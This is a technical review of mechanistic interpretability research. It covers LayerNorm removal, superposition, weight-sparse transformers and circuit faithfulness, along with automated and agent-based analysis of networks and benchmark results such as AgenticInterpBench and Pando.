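*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026) comes closest to measuring how much trouble normalization causes. Somani used a solver, a program that either proves a statement about a circuit or finds a counterexample, on a model with about 8,000 parameters. For a circuit that picks the right closing quotation mark, the solver needed about 113,000 logical statements per connection with normalization and 66,000 without. Replacing attention with short, fixed programs reduced the number to 31,000. The comparison used a kind of normalization that is easier for solvers to handle than LayerNorm, so removing LayerNorm could reduce the number by more.

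Somani then removed LayerNorm from a model the size of GPT-2 small, which raised its loss by only 0.0087, and looked for circuits in the result. The model was still hard to reverse-engineer. The only circuit that chose correctly between two kinds of closing bracket on all 512 new prompts used all 144 attention heads. For quotation marks, a circuit with 17 connections got 511 right, but the full model also had a backup and still answered 1,256 of 1,280 prompts correctly when the circuit's two main heads were removed. Somani could verify a small circuit only after replacing one of these heads with a program. Somani didn't run a matching search on the version with LayerNorm, so removal may have helped somewhat, but it clearly didn't eliminate redundancy or stop functions from being spread over many heads.

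Normalization is therefore a weak predictor of how hard a network is to explain. Nanda's advice to leave it out of toy models still makes sense, because doing so has little downside. Nearly all language models have normalization, so its presence is little help in predicting which ones will be harder to explain.

No one has measured whether analysts work faster without normalization. Baroni and colleagues have released the models needed to test this, with each size of GPT-2 fine-tuned both with and without LayerNorm. Researchers could give both versions to the same analysts or automated agents, ask them to explain the same behaviour, and compare how long they take and how accurate their explanations are.

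## Are networks with fewer connections easier to read?

Networks with fewer connections are easier to read by the usual measure, circuit size. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models with nearly all their weights at zero. These models' circuits for simple tasks were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predict text equally well. But such models need far more computation to train, and the method that finds the circuits can return one the model doesn't use.

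The main reason to expect fewer connections to help is superposition, the storage of more features than there are dimensions.

### Three colours in two neurons

Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, illustrate the idea with colours. Suppose a layer has two neurons and has to record how much red, green and blue an input contains. There aren't enough neurons for one per colour, but each colour can have its own direction:

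red = (1, 0)

green = (−0.5, 0.87)

blue = (−0.5, −0.87)

A later layer reads a colour back by multiplying each neuron's value by the matching number in that colour's pair and adding the two results. If only red is present, the red reading is 1 and the other two are −0.5. These unwanted readings are called interference, and ReLU sets them to zero here because they are negative.

| Colours present | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Red reading | Green reading | Blue reading |
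|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Green | −0.5 | 0.87 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Blue | −0.5 | −0.87 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Red and green | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

*Readings after ReLU, worked out from the three directions.*

The scheme works as long as few colours occur together. Two colours at once each come out at half strength, and all three together cancel out, so white looks the same as black.

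Neuron 1 is hard to interpret on its own because it responds to all three colours, and a value of −0.5 could mean green or blue. Ablating it erases red and weakens the green and blue readings by a quarter, which suggests that the neuron contributes to every colour but doesn't represent any particular one. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

Researchers had already suggested that networks use superposition, but Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) first demonstrated it clearly in *Toy Models of Superposition*. They trained tiny networks to compress five artificial features of differing importance into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were usually all present, the network kept only the two most important. When each feature was absent 80 percent of the time, it stored four, and at 90 percent it stored all five, arranged in a pentagon. The number of nearly perpendicular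 directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so a wide layer has room for far more features than neurons. Elhage and colleagues hypothesized that real networks are "noisily simulating larger, highly sparse networks".

Ivanitskiy and colleagues studied features that are either on or off, in a layer with d neurons and n features. If the features' directions are well spread, the layer can recover almost any combination of up to roughly d/log n active features. Recovery of every combination is guaranteed only up to roughly √d active features, which is on the order of 100 for a layer of 10,000 neurons.

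In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a language model on children's stories and allowed only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP layer to be active at a time, which forces neurons to specialize. Another language model wrote a description of each sampled neuron and then used it to predict which new passages would activate the neuron. Its predictions were right 87 percent of the time for the sparse model and 61 percent for an ordinary model with the same loss, where guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. To produce superposition on purpose, the researchers then trained an ordinary layer of 1,024 neurons to imitate one of the sparse layers. Each ordinary neuron mixed about 150 of the sparse ones. One combined four unrelated patterns, including body parts after "own" and verbs after "they". Since the original layer was sparse by design, the experiment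 shows what happens to separate features when they are compressed into fewer neurons, but not that ordinary models have such features to begin with.

Single neurons may also be better units of analysis than this suggests. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that MLP neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as the features from sparse autoencoders, which represent activations using only a few features at a time. But a short list of neurons is still hard to understand if each neuron has several meanings.

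### Training with most weights at zero

Superposition requires more connections. In the colour example, a later neuron needs two weights to detect green, but it would need only one if green had its own neuron. In a layer with thousands of dimensions, a neuron needs thousands of weights to read a feature spread over all of them. If each neuron can have only a few nonzero weights, training should favour keeping features separate.

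Gao and colleagues enforced this limit directly. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. They started with every weight in use and reduced the number gradually, usually over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, only about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero. A weight at zero still receives updates, so it can become nonzero again if an update makes it large enough. They also kept only a quarter of the activations in most places in the network, a much milder restriction.

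The models learned to predict Python code. Gao and colleagues then wrote 20 tasks, each a choice between two possible next tokens. In one, the model must close a string with a single or double quote, whichever opened it. In another, it must follow a variable name with ".add" if the variable is a set or "+=" if it is a string.

To find the circuit for a task, the researchers gave every node in the network an on/off switch. A node is a single neuron, one channel of an attention head, or one place where a component reads from or writes to a channel of the residual stream. Switching off a node fixes it at its average value over the training text. An optimizer adjusts the switches to keep both the task loss and the number of nodes low. The result is the smallest circuit it can find with a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right token a probability of about 86 percent. A circuit's size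 is its number of edges, which are the nonzero weights between its nodes.

Circuits in the sparse models were, on average across the tasks, about one sixteenth the size of those in dense models with a similar loss on ordinary code. Removing a circuit while leaving the rest intact severely damaged the model's performance on the circuit's task.

Part of the difference comes from counting edges. Almost every possible connection in a dense model has a nonzero weight, so a dense circuit would have more edges than a sparse one even if both had the same number of nodes. Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, avoided this problem by counting nodes instead, in small models trained on simple stories. The sparse models still had smaller circuits on two of three tasks. On the third, deciding whether a sentence ends in a question mark, only two of the three sparse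 models had smaller circuits, and the reduction was smaller.

### How the model closes a string

The circuit for matching quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 edges, few enough to describe completely. Suppose the model has read

print('hello

and has to choose the closing quote.

1. The first MLP layer computes two things at the opening quote. One neuron is positive for either kind of quote, so it detects that a string has opened. The other is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one.
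2. A later attention head uses the first neuron as its key and the second as its value. The query at the last token is practically constant, so the head looks for an opening quote wherever it is.
3. The head copies the value from that position. Here it is negative, which raises the score of the single quote.

The two neurons and two attention channels have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and this circuit uses 9 of them. Gao and colleagues took the low total as a sign that an analyst could have found the circuit by following the weights, without knowing the task in advance. They were less hopeful about the other two circuits they interpreted by hand:

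| Task | Channels and neurons in the explanation | Their edges to the rest of the network |
|---|---|---|
| Close a string | 4 | 41 |
| Close a flat or nested list | 6 | 283 |
| Remember whether a variable is a set or a string | 7 | 100 |

*For the list task, the explanation also leaves out 59 channels and neurons with another 1,217 edges.*

The variable circuit works somewhat like an induction head. One head copies the variable's name to the place where the program defines it, and a later head uses the name to find that place.

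In the list circuit, one attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, and a second head treats a high average as a nested list. The average depends on the number of tokens as well as the number of brackets. Two brackets in 10 tokens give 0.2, but two in 40 give 0.05, which is less than the 0.1 from a single bracket in 10. The circuit therefore predicts that the model will mistake long nested lists for flat ones, and it does. Extra open brackets in a comment before a flat list also make the model close the list with two brackets instead of one.

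Each of the three circuits took roughly a researcher-day of work, including removing leftover nodes by hand and using activation patching to check the descriptions. Gao and colleagues chose these three because they looked simple, so the other 17 would probably take longer. They didn't report how long a circuit from a dense model took, so we don't know how much time the sparsity saved. The pruning is automatic, but tuning its settings took 256 runs for each combination of model and task.

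### What sparsity costs

For a model of a given total size, setting more weights to zero makes circuits smaller and predictions worse. This trade-off is less severe in larger models. If the model gets wider while the number of nonzero weights stays the same, predictions improve and circuits get smaller, because the same number of connections can be arranged in more ways and each neuron has fewer of them. Training on more text also improves predictions but generally makes circuits larger.

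Gao and colleagues could not scale their sparse models beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping them interpretable. GPT-2 small, by comparison, has more than 100 million weights. A sparse model also takes 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as a dense model of similar ability.

Much of the inefficiency of training sparse networks comes from hardware. AI chips are fast because they multiply large, regular blocks of numbers, and scattered nonzero weights don't form such blocks. An Nvidia H100 chip does about 989 trillion operations per second on dense blocks and about 60 trillion on everything else. Training also has to compute updates for the weights at zero, since any of them might become nonzero again. Gao and colleagues expect improvements but think that sparse models will never be as efficient as dense ones, and they rule out training a frontier model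 this way. They hope instead to build readable models up to the level of GPT-3.

### Can an analyst read a single weight?

A circuit explains what some weights do for one task, but the same weights may do other things elsewhere. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, studied single MLP weights across all kinds of text. They set one weight at a time to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed. A language model then wrote up to 100 short Python functions, each meant to pick out those places, and the best one became the weight's description.

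Each description was a function that predicts where in the text a weight matters. It was tested by removing the weight and then restoring it only in those places. To pass, this had to undo at least 75 percent of the damage from removing the weight, while restoring it everywhere else could undo at most 25 percent. The function also couldn't select more than half of the text, because otherwise one that selected all of it would pass. One weight whose description passed matters at the words "import" and "from" in Python code.

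| Model | Passed on one new sample of text | Passed reliably on ten new samples |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse, trained on code | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, trained on stories | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, trained on the same stories | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m (dense) | 5.0% | 0.4% |

*Share of nonzero weights with a working description, from Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim. Their abstract gives 12 to 31 percent for sparse models, which matches neither column.*

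The comparison between the two models trained on stories is the most informative, because they have the same architecture and training text. The share of weights that were reliably described was over six times as large in the sparse model. The percentages themselves are less meaningful, because they changed by up to 30 points depending on which language model wrote the descriptions, although the order of the four models stayed the same.

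Even in the best case, 85 percent of the nonzero weights had no reliable description. Some of these weights may have a role that the functions can't express, since most functions depended only on a word and its immediate neighbours. A description also specifies only when a weight matters, not what it computes, which is a lower standard than Gao and colleagues applied to their three circuits.

### A small circuit can be the wrong one

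The number of edges in a circuit is only a proxy for how well someone can understand it. Gao and colleagues also tested whether circuits still worked when each node's activity was replaced with one of just two values, "on" or "off". If a circuit still works, an analyst only has to explain when each node is on, not how strongly. At a fixed total size, models with fewer nonzero weights had smaller circuits but generally did worse on this test, though the results were noisy.

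A more serious problem is that a small circuit may not be what the model uses. Drori gave the pruning method a nonsensical task, in which the correct next word after "when leo went to the woods," was "is", or "when" if the name was female. The method found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was over 95 percent accurate. The sensible version, predicting "he" or "she", took about 10 nodes. By choosing which nodes to remove, pruning can evidently assemble a circuit for a task the model never learned.

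Circuits for sensible tasks had similar faults. In one circuit, an attention head spread its attention evenly over the sentence, though in the full model it focused on the name. Some nodes changed their meaning after pruning. One responded to male names in the full model but to female names in the circuit.

Drori also tested whether circuits follow the same rule as the model on sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him". The two people had opposite genders in every sentence used for pruning, so a circuit could choose the right pronoun by matching the first person's gender or by picking the opposite of the second person's. The full model was right 81 percent of the time when both names had the same gender, so it must mostly have matched the first name. Of 100 pruning runs, 77 reached the target loss, but many of those 77 circuits picked the opposite of the second person's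 gender and failed on nearly all same-gender sentences.

Normalization makes this kind of error easier to make because it enlarges whatever pruning leaves in the residual stream, so a few nodes can seem to do what normally takes many. When Drori held the normalization at the full model's values, the circuits became much larger but did not consistently generalize better.

These results don't all apply to the original study. Drori replaced removed nodes with zeros because that gave smaller circuits, while Gao and colleagues used averages. Drori suspects that averages would have given more faithful circuits, but that the circuit for choosing a pronoun would then have needed about 100 nodes. Still, both versions of the method select circuits for low loss and small size, and neither penalizes a circuit for working differently from the model.

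The circuits that Gao and colleagues checked by hand are therefore more convincing than the 16-fold average. The list circuit correctly predicted mistakes that the full model makes on unusual inputs, a kind of test that many of Drori's circuits failed. The average covers all 20 tasks and depends on automatic pruning, and nobody has shown that a method that also requires faithfulness would give a similar result.

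### Do ordinary models work the same way?

A readable model is of limited use if ordinary models solve the same tasks differently. Equally accurate networks can solve modular addition in different ways, for example. Gao and colleagues offer some evidence that sparse and dense models are similar. The tokens that sparse models predict poorly tend to be the ones that dense models predict poorly, and the overlap is about as strong as between two dense models that started from different random weights. Dense models of similar ability also make the same mistake with long nested lists. But both observations concern behaviour, and similar mistakes can have different causes.

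Their more direct reply is to train a sparse model alongside an existing dense one and connect the two with bridges. Each bridge is a pair of simple maps placed before an attention or MLP layer. One map converts the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and the other converts them back. They train the system so that a run can start in one model, cross a bridge, and finish in the other with the dense model's usual prediction.

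An analyst can then find a meaningful node in the sparse model, change it, and carry the change over to the dense model. Gao and colleagues tried this with four-layer models. They changed the sparse model's channel for quote type from "double" to "single" and sent the change across the bridge. The dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote. In a second test, they changed a channel that marks lines ending in a colon, such as "while True". This made the dense model more likely to put a colon after "return True", but the effect was weaker.

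The two tests are a partial answer at best. They show that the dense model stores something corresponding to the sparse model's channels and uses it in its predictions, but not that it computes those quantities in the same steps. The researchers also chose both nodes by hand and described the results as preliminary.

*Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) starts from the dense model's own weights, so it doesn't need a separately trained sparse model. It approximates each weight matrix as the product of two sparse ones, which amounts to adding a layer of intermediate units with few connections. For example, linking each of four inputs directly to each of four outputs with a weight of 1 takes 16 connections, but a single intermediate unit that adds up the inputs and passes the sum to each output needs only eight.

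They did this for all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 small and then fine-tuned the remaining weights. For comparison, they trained a sparse model from scratch with the same number of nonzero weights, about 27 million. The two models had nearly the same loss, 3.44 and 3.45, but the decomposition used less than 1 percent as much text. On two of four tasks, the two models' circuits were similar in quality. On the other two, removing the circuit from the model trained from scratch barely hurt performance or improved it, while the decomposed model's circuits still passed this removal test.

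Obtaining sparse connections this way takes much less compute and keeps the analysis closer to the model people use. Yan and colleagues also decomposed a single matrix in a model with 27 billion parameters and again found circuits with fewer edges than other methods did. However, fine-tuning changes the weights, so the fully decomposed GPT-2 is still a substitute for the original. The new units also don't always have one clear meaning. Among six of the highest-ranked units for a number-comparison task, four seemed to respond to numbers or quantities and two to syntax or names.

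## Which networks defeat automated analysis?

Automated analysis mostly succeeds on networks that have learned a short procedure with discrete steps, and mostly fails on the rest. An automated analyst, whether a fixed program or an AI agent, can examine dozens of networks under the same conditions, which a human researcher can't. Its failures are therefore evidence of what makes a network hard to reverse-engineer, although some come from the analyst's limits.

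### From recurrent networks to Python

*Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes MIPS, an early program of this kind. MIPS trains a recurrent network on a task, then tries to turn the trained network into Python code without human help. The networks in AlgZoo are also recurrent.

1. MIPS trains networks of different sizes and keeps the smallest one it finds that does the task perfectly.
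2. It rewrites the network's memory in simpler coordinates, which doesn't change the outputs, and rounds weights that are almost whole numbers.
3. It runs the network and looks for discrete states in the memory. For example, if a memory value is always 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 or 7.7, all the gaps are multiples of 1.5, so MIPS can relabel the values as 1, 2, 4 and 5.
4. It lists which state follows from each combination of state and input, searches for a short formula that fits the list, and puts the formula into a Python template.

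MIPS recovered a program from a network that adds binary numbers. The program uses the carrying method taught in school. It adds the two digits and the carry, writes 1 if the total is odd, and carries 1 if the total is more than 1.

MIPS produced a correct program for 32 of 62 tasks. Michaud and colleagues had already discarded tasks that the networks couldn't learn, so the 30 failures are failures to extract a program. In several families of tasks, a slightly larger version was enough to cause one:

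| Task | Solved | Not solved |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the last k numbers | k = 2 to 7 | none |
| Parity of the last k bits | k = 2 and 3 | k = 4 |
| Adding two numbers written in base b | b = 2 | b = 3 to 7 |
| Running total modulo m | m = 3 | m = 4 to 8 |

*Selected from the results of Michaud and colleagues.*

Some of these failures probably come from the method. If the memory stores bits, MIPS tries every way of matching the memory's states to strings of bits. There are 24 ways for two bits, 40,320 for three and about 21 trillion for four. MIPS also stops searching for whole-number formulas at six symbols. GPT-4 Turbo, a language model that saw only example inputs and outputs, wrote correct programs for 11 of the 30 tasks that MIPS failed, so a simple rule existed for those 11.

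Michaud and colleagues identified two main problems in the networks themselves. Some networks had nearly discrete but noisy memory, so the list of states had a few wrong entries and no exact formula fitted it, though a person could still have recognized the rule. Others stored continuous quantities, which MIPS can't represent. It failed for this reason on networks that report the most frequent number so far. It also failed to extract the running maximum, one of the few parts of ARC's 432-weight network that human analysts worked out.

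MIPS succeeded on 22 of the 24 networks that turn their memory into an answer with a single linear step, but on only 10 of the other 38. The linear step may not be the reason, because most of those 24 networks had very simple tasks, such as adding up recent numbers or repeating an earlier one. MIPS also failed on all five networks with more than seven memory dimensions.

### Turning transformers into programs

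In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) did something similar for small transformers. RASP is a programming language whose basic operations correspond to what attention and MLP layers do. They first rewrote the whole transformer as a RASP program, with a separate variable for each path through the network. This translation is exact if LayerNorm can be replaced by a fixed linear step. They then removed lines and substituted simpler operations, and counted the result as a success if it gave the same answers as the transformer on at least 90 percent of inputs.

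For the task of finding the most frequent letter in a string, adding layers made the search much larger without making the algorithm longer. Before pruning, the program had 56 lines for a one-layer transformer and 16,201,616 for a four-layer one. Pruning reduced both programs to three lines, in which attention collects each letter's share of the string and the shares become the scores.

Whether a transformer could be decompiled depended heavily on whether it still worked on inputs longer than those it had trained on. Huang and colleagues trained on inputs of up to about 50 symbols and tested on 51 to 150. They could decompile the transformers for all eight algorithmic tasks that passed this test and for none of the three that failed. For formal languages, such as correctly nested brackets, they succeeded on nine of the 14 that passed and none of the three that failed.

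This makes performance on longer inputs a useful warning sign, because anyone can measure it before starting the analysis. It is more informative than accuracy on ordinary inputs, which is also high for many unexplained networks. But good performance on longer inputs doesn't guarantee a readable program, as the five remaining languages show. When the analysis fails, that shows only that the method found no short program in its particular programming language. Normalization also caused at least one failure. The method worked for brackets nested up to 2, 4 or 12 deep but not 3, because the LayerNorm in that transformer couldn't be made linear.

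### Agents that test hypotheses

AI agents can choose their own experiments, so they aren't limited to one kind of solution. Grading these agents requires networks whose algorithms are already known. The compiler Tracr produces such networks by converting RASP programs into transformer weights. Compiled weights don't resemble trained ones, so a collection called InterpBench contains retrained versions of the compiled networks. The training keeps each step of the program in its assigned component and penalizes contributions from other components.

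*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) introduces AgenticInterpBench, a benchmark of 163 labelled components in 84 of these networks. The circuits average about two components and have at most ten. The agent receives the list of components and five input-output examples. It has to assign each component one of five roles, describe what the component does, and identify the circuit's task.

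Khan and colleagues had four language models follow the same procedure, called HyVE. One network reports the fraction of letters so far that are "x", so the input c, x, a gives 0, 1/2, 1/3. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 analysed its first MLP layer as follows:

1. **Observe.** The layer's output for "x" was very different from its output for other letters, which were all nearly alike.
2. **Hypothesize.** The agent proposed that the layer detects "x".
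3. **Validate.** It replaced the output for "x" with the output for another letter, and then did the reverse. Each time, the network's answers changed almost exactly as they would if the letter itself had changed.

If the test contradicts the hypothesis, the agent proposes another, up to a limit of three.

| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3-Coder-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct roles | 74% | 79% | 76% | 67% |
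| Quality of descriptions (0 to 1) | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Correct tasks | 63% | 75% | 83% | 25% |
| Quality of test plans (0 to 2) | 1.71 | 1.24 | 1.41 | 0.71 |
| Code that ran without errors | 52% | 93% | 80% | 62% |

*Results from Khan and colleagues. People graded the test plans, for 17 components.*

The best figures, 79 percent of roles and 83 percent of tasks, overstate the agents' ability. Seventy-two of the 163 components have the same role, so an agent that always gave that answer would get 44 percent right. The descriptions, which require more understanding, scored much lower. An agent can also guess the task from the examples, and HyVE's instructions tell it to trust the examples over its own findings if they conflict. On 31 of the tasks, Khan and colleagues also ran Claude Code, a general-purpose agent, without the HyVE procedure. It identified as many tasks as HyVE did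 with the same model, although it intervened on the network in only 15 cases and never loaded it in four.

Validation was the weakest step. For the three stronger models, 16 of the 17 hypotheses that people graded followed fully from the observations, but the tests of hypotheses were often less convincing. In the "x" network, for instance, one agent proposed that an attention head computes the running fraction, and planned to remove the head and see how the answers changed. This test would show that the head matters, but not whether it attends to all positions equally or mainly to the "x"s. The head attends to all positions equally, and an agent's final description got this wrong.

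GPT-5.4 planned the best tests, but almost half of its code failed to run, often because of ordinary programming mistakes. Claude planned weaker tests but nearly always wrote code that ran. Skipping validation reduced the share of correct tasks by 1 to 14 percentage points and the quality of descriptions by at most 0.07. The agents had therefore guessed most of their correct answers before testing them.

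Many of the failures thus reflect the agents' skill and are weak evidence about the networks. Khan and colleagues also don't break the results down by component type or circuit size, so we can't tell from the averages which networks were hardest. They have released the benchmark, and rerunning it with such a breakdown would be cheap, at an API cost of $0.40 to $1.76 per circuit for the three commercial models.

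### Ten components of Llama-3-8B

Khan and colleagues also tried three of the models on a circuit in an ordinary language model, Llama-3-8B, which adds three numbers in prompts of the form "A+B+C=". Five of its ten components are attention heads that carry the numbers to the final position. The third number has two backup heads:

| Heads removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Main head for A | 19% |
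| Main head for B | 37% |
| Main head for C | 75% |
| First backup for C only | 98% |
| Main head and first backup for C | 41% |
| Main head and both backups for C | 12% |

*From Khan and colleagues' tests on 99 prompts.*

Four other components seem to produce the answer when an analyst reads their outputs directly, but removing any one of them has almost no effect. An agent that relied on direct readings would overestimate their importance.

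Claude Sonnet 4.6 explained eight components correctly and two partly. It first proposed that the second backup head was a main head for C, but removing that head alone had no effect. It then proposed that the head was a backup and removed it together with the other two heads for C, and accuracy fell. GPT-5.4 got six components right, three partly right and one wrong. Gemini 3.1 Pro got one right and seven wrong, mostly because it treated direct readings as evidence of cause.

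Gemini had identified the most tasks on the benchmark, but success on clean networks is a poor predictor of success on Llama's circuit, which contains the kind of overlap that InterpBench's training discourages. However, one circuit is not enough to rank the models, and Khan and colleagues worked out the reference answers themselves.

The agents also had a large advantage because they didn't have to identify the ten components to examine or search for backups among all the model's heads.

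### Analysis or recall?

An agent can also succeed by recalling a published answer from its training data. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, built an agent on Claude Opus 4.1 and tested it on six published circuits. When they asked Claude about GPT-2 small's indirect-object circuit without letting it run any experiments, it listed the heads by layer and number and described their roles. When it couldn't recall a circuit, it could often guess a plausible algorithm from the task. To avoid testing recall, Khan and colleagues left the indirect-object networks out of their benchmark and chose a Llama circuit published after the reported training cutoffs of the models they tested.

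To test whether the agent used its experimental results at all, Haklay and colleagues mixed them with randomly shuffled ones. Its accuracy on the indirect-object circuit dropped substantially once shuffled results made up more than 70 percent of the mixture, so it wasn't relying on memory alone. With less shuffling, its accuracy barely changed, which could mean either that it was recalling the answer or that it could still detect the pattern.

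The published answers aren't fully reliable either. One study labelled a head in Pythia-160M a "previous-token head", but in 150 ordinary texts the head attended most to the previous token only 42 percent of the time. An agent that described this head accurately could lose marks for it. Haklay and colleagues suggest a test that needs no published answer. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should hardly change the model's output. By this test, the experts' groupings of heads were usually better than the agents', and both were better than random ones.

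Giving the agent more freedom to experiment didn't clearly help. It made about 14 tool calls per component but did no better than the same model reading a fixed set of results once.

### Harder rules in the same model

*Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) kept the model the same and varied the task. It trained 720 copies of a 2-billion-parameter language model to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten listed facts. Each decision followed a hidden rule, a decision tree that used one to four of the facts. An agent saw ten decisions, sometimes with the output of one interpretability tool, and had to predict the rest.

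| Facts in the rule | Accuracy, decisions only | Accuracy with the tool | Finding the right facts, decisions only | Finding the right facts with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.4% | 96.6% | 92.5% | 98.6% |
| 2 | 83.9% | 90.4% | 75.5% | 90.2% |
| 3 | 64.5% | 70.9% | 44.5% | 67.9% |
| 4 | 57.2% | 60.8% | 34.0% | 56.7% |

*Results for models that had no training in explaining themselves. The tool is relevance patching, the best overall. The last two columns are F1 scores, which penalize both missed facts and wrong ones.*

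With four facts, even with the best tool, the agent scored barely above the 50 to 60 percent it could get by always giving the more common answer. Much of this decline is unrelated to reading the network, because a tree with four facts contains 15 separate tests and ten decisions can't reveal them all. Looking inside the network helped most clearly with identifying the relevant facts, where the advantage grew from 6 to 23 points as the rules became more complex. The tool estimates how strongly each fact influences the decision, but it doesn't show the thresholds.

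Most other tools, including sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing, hardly helped. An AI research agent then spent about 25 hours trying 78 variations and improved accuracy by only one or two points over relevance patching.

### What newer agents can read

Nobody seems to have published AgenticInterpBench results for newer models, but other tests suggest these models still struggle. On *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026), which tests models' research on sparse autoencoder features, Kimi K3 and Claude Opus 5 scored 66 and 65, compared with 86 for an expert.

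The most striking success involved a network that plays the video game Breakout. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-6 Astra to write the network's weights directly, without training. They then gave the weights to Claude Opus 5.5 and a separate run of Astra, which could analyse them with Python but not run the network. Within about six minutes, both had translated the network into a program that chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. The program predicts where the ball will land and moves the paddle there.

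This network has 20,486 weights, 47 times as many as the one that ARC can't explain. But only 815 of them are nonzero, and its units act as on/off switches. The agents recovered what was in effect a program that Astra had compiled.

Trained networks were harder to analyze. Goworek and colleagues trained networks on three new games and gave Astra the weights, this time without any tools. For a version of Whac-A-Mole, Astra identified all nine holes and recognized that some held something dangerous. But it incorrectly inferred that the player collects moles by stepping on them; the player has to stand still to hit one. The holes' positions are visible in the first layer, where each weight belongs to one square of the board and one kind of object, and a person can also see them in a simple heatmap, while the effect of each action depends on how the layers work together.

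The comparison isn't quite fair, because the agents had Python for the written network but not for the trained ones. Even so, *Weight Oracles* (2026) also found that combining weights is harder than reading them. In that study, a language model trained to predict the output of tiny one-layer transformers from their weights stalled at 45 percent accuracy, and reached 99 percent only when the calculation was broken into steps.

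## Can results on small models forecast the work for frontier systems?

Researchers can't yet use results on small models to forecast how much work it would take to reverse-engineer a frontier system, one of the most capable AI models of the day. They have rarely recorded how long an explanation took, and nobody has measured how that time grows with the size of the network. A rough calculation gives anywhere from thousands of researcher-years to about a million, depending on the growth rate assumed.

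### What a forecast needs

Builders can estimate the cost of a house from its floor area because they have records of many finished houses. To estimate the work of reverse-engineering a neural network in a similar way, analysts need a unit of effort, a fixed level of understanding at which an explanation counts as finished, properties they can measure before they start, and a tested rule for predicting effort from those properties.

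| Requirement | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Unit of effort | Researcher-hours, computing time, API costs | Hours for many networks, recorded by comparable analysts |
| Fixed grade of understanding | ARC's two tests, surprise accounting and squared error against compute | A demanding test that anyone has passed on a large trained model |
| Measurable predictors | Depth, width, circuit size, performance on longer inputs | Evidence of how any of these relates to hours |
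| Tested scaling rule | An error formula for random MLPs, partly conjecture | Any rule for trained networks |

The unit of effort is the closest to being ready, because METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has faced a similar problem. METR rates how difficult a task is for AI by how long it takes skilled people. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, checked this unit on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. The difficulty for AI hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI systems than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Researcher-hours could be just as uneven as a measure of how hard networks are to explain, and interpretability researchers don't have the data to check.

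The level of understanding required matters at least as much. Describing a few neurons of ARC's 432-weight network would take an analyst far fewer hours than predicting the network's accuracy from its weights.

### Hours spent on large models

In the early 2020s, most circuit studies looked at small language models such as GPT-2 small. Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, tried the same methods on Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters. They studied how the model, once it has worked out the right answer to a multiple-choice question, finds the letter from A to D that labels it.

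Direct logit attribution worked well for locating the last components in this circuit. It covers all of the model's 5,120 attention heads and 80 MLP layers at once, and 45 of these components supplied 80 percent of the total direct contribution to the right letter's logit. Copying the outputs of all 45 from one question's run into another's recovered most of the model's performance.

Working out what the components do was harder. Lieberum and colleagues concentrated on a group of heads that attend to the correct letter and copy it. They could reduce these heads' queries and keys to three dimensions without harming performance, and guessed that the three dimensions encode "nth item in a list". If so, the heads should work equally well with other labels, such as O, E, B and P. But with random letters, the simplified heads recovered only a third to a half of the loss, so they must also rely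 on something specific to A, B, C and D.

Lieberum and colleagues called the work very labour intensive but didn't report any hours. They also left out of their analysis how the model decides which answer is right, and chose six subjects that Chinchilla is good at because they expected the circuit to be easier to find there. Even a record of their hours would have shown only how long it took to partially explain part of one behaviour. Still, different parts of the work seem to grow at different rates. Existing methods were enough to locate components at 70 billion parameters, but describing them remained difficult.

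Anthropic has published how many hours a newer method, circuit tracing, actually takes. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku. They trained a substitute for the model's MLP layers with 30 million features, most of which are inactive on any given prompt. They then built attribution graphs, each of which shows how the features active on a single prompt influenced one another and the answer. Even for short prompts, such graphs can contain thousands of nodes (Birardi and Paulo, *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, 2025), so analysts prune them and group related features by hand.

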